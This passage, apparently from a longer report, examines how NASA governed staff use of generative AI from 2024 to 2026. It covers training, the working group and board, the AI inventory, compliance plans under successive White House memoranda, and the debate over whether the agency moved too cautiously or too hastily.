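For systems that contractors build for NASA, Salvagnini described a "trust but verify" model. The contractor does its own testing, and NASA has to be satisfied with the results and able to see how the contractor got them. This model suits a spacecraft supplier, which needs NASA's approval. NASA has much less influence over a company that adds a chatbot to office software used worldwide. NASA can test the finished feature or decline to switch it on, but it probably can't ask for the development records.

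### The Summer of AI

At the May 2024 staff meeting, Salvagnini announced a training campaign called the Summer of AI. He wanted participation to be "off the charts", according to the Elon Musk Podcast transcript. The material had to suit both people who had built careers on specialised AI and people who first heard of AI when ChatGPT made the news. He told Aerospace America that the specialists also needed the training, because a doctorate in autonomous systems does not cover the privacy and ethical problems of using a chatbot for tasks such as hiring.

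The campaign reached nearly 4,000 people in 90 days, according to NASA's September 2024 compliance plan. That would be just over a fifth of the agency's employees, though the count may include contractors or interns. NASA's *CISTO Summer 2024 Interns Take on AI and Other Challenges* presents the work of 17 Goddard interns as part of the same campaign.

This is a respectable turnout for a first summer, but the plan does not give the number of courses people finished or any measure of what they learned. Someone who took one short course may count the same as someone who took ten. Most of the workforce apparently did not take part, and they had the same access to ChatGPT on NASA computers as those who did.

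Salvagnini told Federal News Network that the guardrails headquarters might set could include courses employees should take before using generative AI at work. It is unclear whether NASA made any of these courses compulsory. A requirement would have fitted his argument, because he relied on employees to catch errors that nobody had tested for.

### The working group and the board

NASA's AI Strategic Working Group, with a member from each organisation in the agency, was due to meet for the first time on 23 May 2024, the day after the staff meeting. Salvagnini said NASA had chosen to "start at a lower level and work up". The group would hear what different centres were doing with AI, partly so that two of them did not pay to build the same thing.

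Headquarters would set broad conditions, and each centre or mission organisation would write rules to suit its own work. Salvagnini had spent his first year at NASA setting up data governance in the same way. He told Federal News Network that people did not want headquarters to impose one solution and tell them to "take it or leave it".

For example, headquarters could require everyone to keep sensitive data out of public chatbots. A science group could also require a second person to review any analysis code a chatbot writes, while a personnel office could forbid staff to use chatbots to rank job applicants. Neither extra rule would make much sense for the other office. The drawback is that an employee who moves between centres may find different rules, and a centre with little interest in the subject may write hardly any.

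NASA added a board of senior leaders above the working group. Under its charter (NASA, 2025), the board plans to meet quarterly and reviews AI policy, risk measures and the yearly inventory. The deputy administrator chairs it and makes the decisions, while the other members only advise. The chief AI officer takes over when the chair is absent. So although Salvagnini built the system from the bottom up, he usually did not make the final decisions.

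The charter took effect on 28 January 2025 and runs for four years. It cites Biden's AI order as one of its authorities, although Trump had revoked that order eight days earlier.

### What the inventory counts

NASA must report its uses of AI to the White House each year. In mid-2024 Salvagnini said the agency had reported more than 400 in the past, and that changes in the rules might raise or lower the number. The 2024 list had 18 uses. The next list had 425, the second-highest total in the government, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Jennifer Dooren of NASA said the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that the new list included research projects missing from the earlier one.

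The totals therefore don't measure how quickly NASA adopted AI. They are an even worse measure of AI use in office work, because a chatbot can be a single entry whether it has ten users or 7,000.

The inventory is more useful for finding risky uses. Under the Biden rules, agencies had to identify AI that could affect people's safety or rights. Salvagnini explained that at NASA, the safety category would include AI that helps move a vehicle through air or space. The rights category might include software that sorts job applicants, which NASA was considering but not yet using. He also wanted the inventory to show him and his colleagues how the rest of the agency was using AI. NASA planned an internal registry that would cover uses it did not have to report, with a named contact for each.

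### The 2024 compliance plan

NASA's plan of 23 September 2024 explained how the agency would follow M-24-10, the White House budget office's memorandum on AI from that March. On generative AI, NASA promised to:

- offer several cloud-based AI tools during the 2025 fiscal year, if the budget allowed
- approve AI features in ordinary office software and speed up the approval process
- update Seaton's 2023 guidance that autumn, with short policy memos when new problems came up
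- publish an AI strategy by March 2025

NASA also said it strongly emphasised human checks on AI output, especially from generative AI. If a system that could affect safety or rights did not meet the federal rules, the agency would first try to fix it or consider a waiver. One team would write the waiver and another would review it, and then the chief AI officer and other senior officials, such as those responsible for safety, would decide whether to approve it. The agency would order people to stop using the system only as "a last resort".

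NASA kept at least some of these promises. ChatGSFC was available by September 2025, though the full version of Copilot was not due until after the fiscal year ended. NASA's directive on AI media cites generative AI guidance from the chief AI officer, which shows that staff also had this guidance by that September. The directive links to an internal site, so outsiders cannot compare the guidance with Seaton's email.

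Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a law fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), read 31 agencies' plans that autumn. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (2024), she found most of them vague and detached from the systems agencies were using. She wrote that NASA, in its section on talent, praises its technical staff and their chances to learn more about AI but omits the skills needed to govern it, manage its risks and assess its effects on safety and rights.

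She is mostly right about that section, which mentions "responsible adoption" only in its last sentence. But elsewhere in the plan, NASA includes its safety office in workshops on risky uses, so it had not forgotten those skills altogether. NASA also published the plan on the due date, which about half of agencies missed. Tobin-Miyaji names other agencies when she criticizes plans that depend on internal documents, but her criticism also applies to NASA, where staff were still working from Seaton's email.

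### The change of emphasis in 2025

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept the post of chief AI officer. Announcing the policy, the White House said the government would "no longer impose unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" on American AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026).

M-25-21 kept much of the earlier system but merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact" AI. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* describes high-impact AI as AI behind decisions with a "legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety". Agencies have to test such a system before using it, assess its impact and maintain human oversight, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver.

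Under M-25-21, a system counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this test was "extremely narrow", and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought it could serve as a loophole. According to Tobin-Miyaji, however, the earlier Biden memorandum used the same test.

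Dooren said in spring 2026 that NASA had one high-impact use of AI, and that three others had looked as if they might be high-impact but did not meet the criteria on closer assessment. Drafting a report with a chatbot would normally fall outside the category, as it would have under Biden. The change of memorandum therefore made little practical difference to most office work, and staff still depended on NASA's own rules.

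Salvagnini's September 2025 slides set out NASA's AI strategy, which had three goals. One was to advance AI "with speed, security, and integrity". Under this goal, NASA would bring in new tools faster, provide the computing to "accelerate AI adoption" and regularly add to its list of approved tools. The other two goals were to spread AI across the workforce and across NASA's missions. Salvagnini also listed an "AI Acceleration Team" and AI agents among the year's priorities.

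NASA was slow to make the strategy public. Under M-25-21, agencies had to publish a strategy and a new compliance plan by 30 September 2025. When FedScoop looked for them that October, NASA had not produced both. The agency mentioned the government shutdown in its reply, but the shutdown began on 1 October, the day after the deadline.

Salvagnini probably did not change his mind about speed. In 2024 he was already pressing for faster access to tools, and in a webinar that year, described by NASA, he expected AI to become a digital assistant for "every member of the workforce". Tobin-Miyaji was criticising agencies for stressing AI development over oversight while Biden was still president. Salvagnini also kept his main safeguard, since the 2025 slides include advice to project managers that a "human in the loop is still essential".

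Salvagnini talked repeatedly about bias and privacy in 2024, but neither word appears in the slides for his 2025 presentation. The administration's priorities are the most likely explanation, though in 2025 he was speaking to project managers about their work, while in 2024 interviewers and staff had asked him about risks. Slides presenting an agency's strategy are also weak evidence of what one official privately thought.

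The agents are a more substantial change. A user can check an email drafted by an assistant before it goes out, but if an agent also sends the email, the user may not be able to check it until afterwards, unless someone designs a pause into the agent. The slides do not explain where the person would step in, and Salvagnini's idea of "assistive" intelligence is incomplete without that explanation.

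### Too cautious or too hasty

Two outside experts disagreed about NASA's pace when FedScoop reported on the ChatGPT emails in 2024. Greg Falco, the Cornell professor who feared that rivals would outpace NASA, thought the agency tended to fall behind on new computing technology and had become very risk-averse. He did not expect generative AI to run the most dangerous parts of a mission, but thought it could make other work more efficient within three to five years. He also cited China's government-funded research as a reason not to wait.

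Sean Costigan, of the cybersecurity company Red Sift, said there should be "no rush" to adopt a technology without fully understanding its opportunities and risks. He worried about misinformation, data security and reduced human oversight, in space and on the ground.

Salvagnini would presumably have replied to Falco that he was already trying to go faster, starting with work where mistakes do fairly little harm. For instance, NASA was piloting generative AI on recurring financial reports, where the format stays the same and only the numbers change. Salvagnini had worries similar to Costigan's about data and oversight, and his answers were protected systems, training and a responsible human. He also told Aerospace America that NASA would try some uses, find them unreliable and drop them.

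He differs from Costigan on that last point, because NASA would be learning about the risks by using the technology. Learning this way seems right for office work. Nobody fully understands why a large language model gives a particular answer, so Costigan's condition, taken literally, would rule these tools out indefinitely while staff kept using them at home. But for a system that could endanger a crew, Costigan's standard is much closer to what NASA already does.

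### What lasted under Murphy

Most of the structure remained after Salvagnini's tenure. NASA's *AI Inventory* page for 2026 states that the working group contributed to that year's list. Two years earlier, under Salvagnini, NASA gathered the entries from a wider community of researchers through a new web tool. On the NASA podcast recorded in May 2026, Murphy said he had looked at more than 600 examples of AI use. NASA leaves researchers largely free to try out prototypes, but asks for more testing as the possible effects on safety, rights or resources grow.

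Murphy also kept the rule that employees answer for their work. He advised them not to let a chatbot reply to everything in their inbox: "You don't know what it will say." He said staff who use AI to summarise a document or write an executive summary should acknowledge it there. This goes further than the 2025 media directive, which exempts text-only documents.

Murphy agreed with Salvagnini that data needed attention too. He wanted consistent practices across NASA so that its parts did not keep rebuilding the same solutions. Salvagnini had warned about duplicated effort at the 2024 staff meeting, and two years of shared meetings had evidently not ended it. Duplication is predictable when each centre makes its own decisions, and the working group has no power to overrule the centres.

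Training seems to have declined the most. When the podcast's host recalled the Summer of AI and asked what was available now, Murphy said the opportunities were "primarily discussion based". He encouraged staff to join those discussions and find the AI experts at their own centres, and said a more concentrated programme would follow. By then NASA was using far more generative AI than in the summer of 2024, when most staff had no approved tool to practise on.
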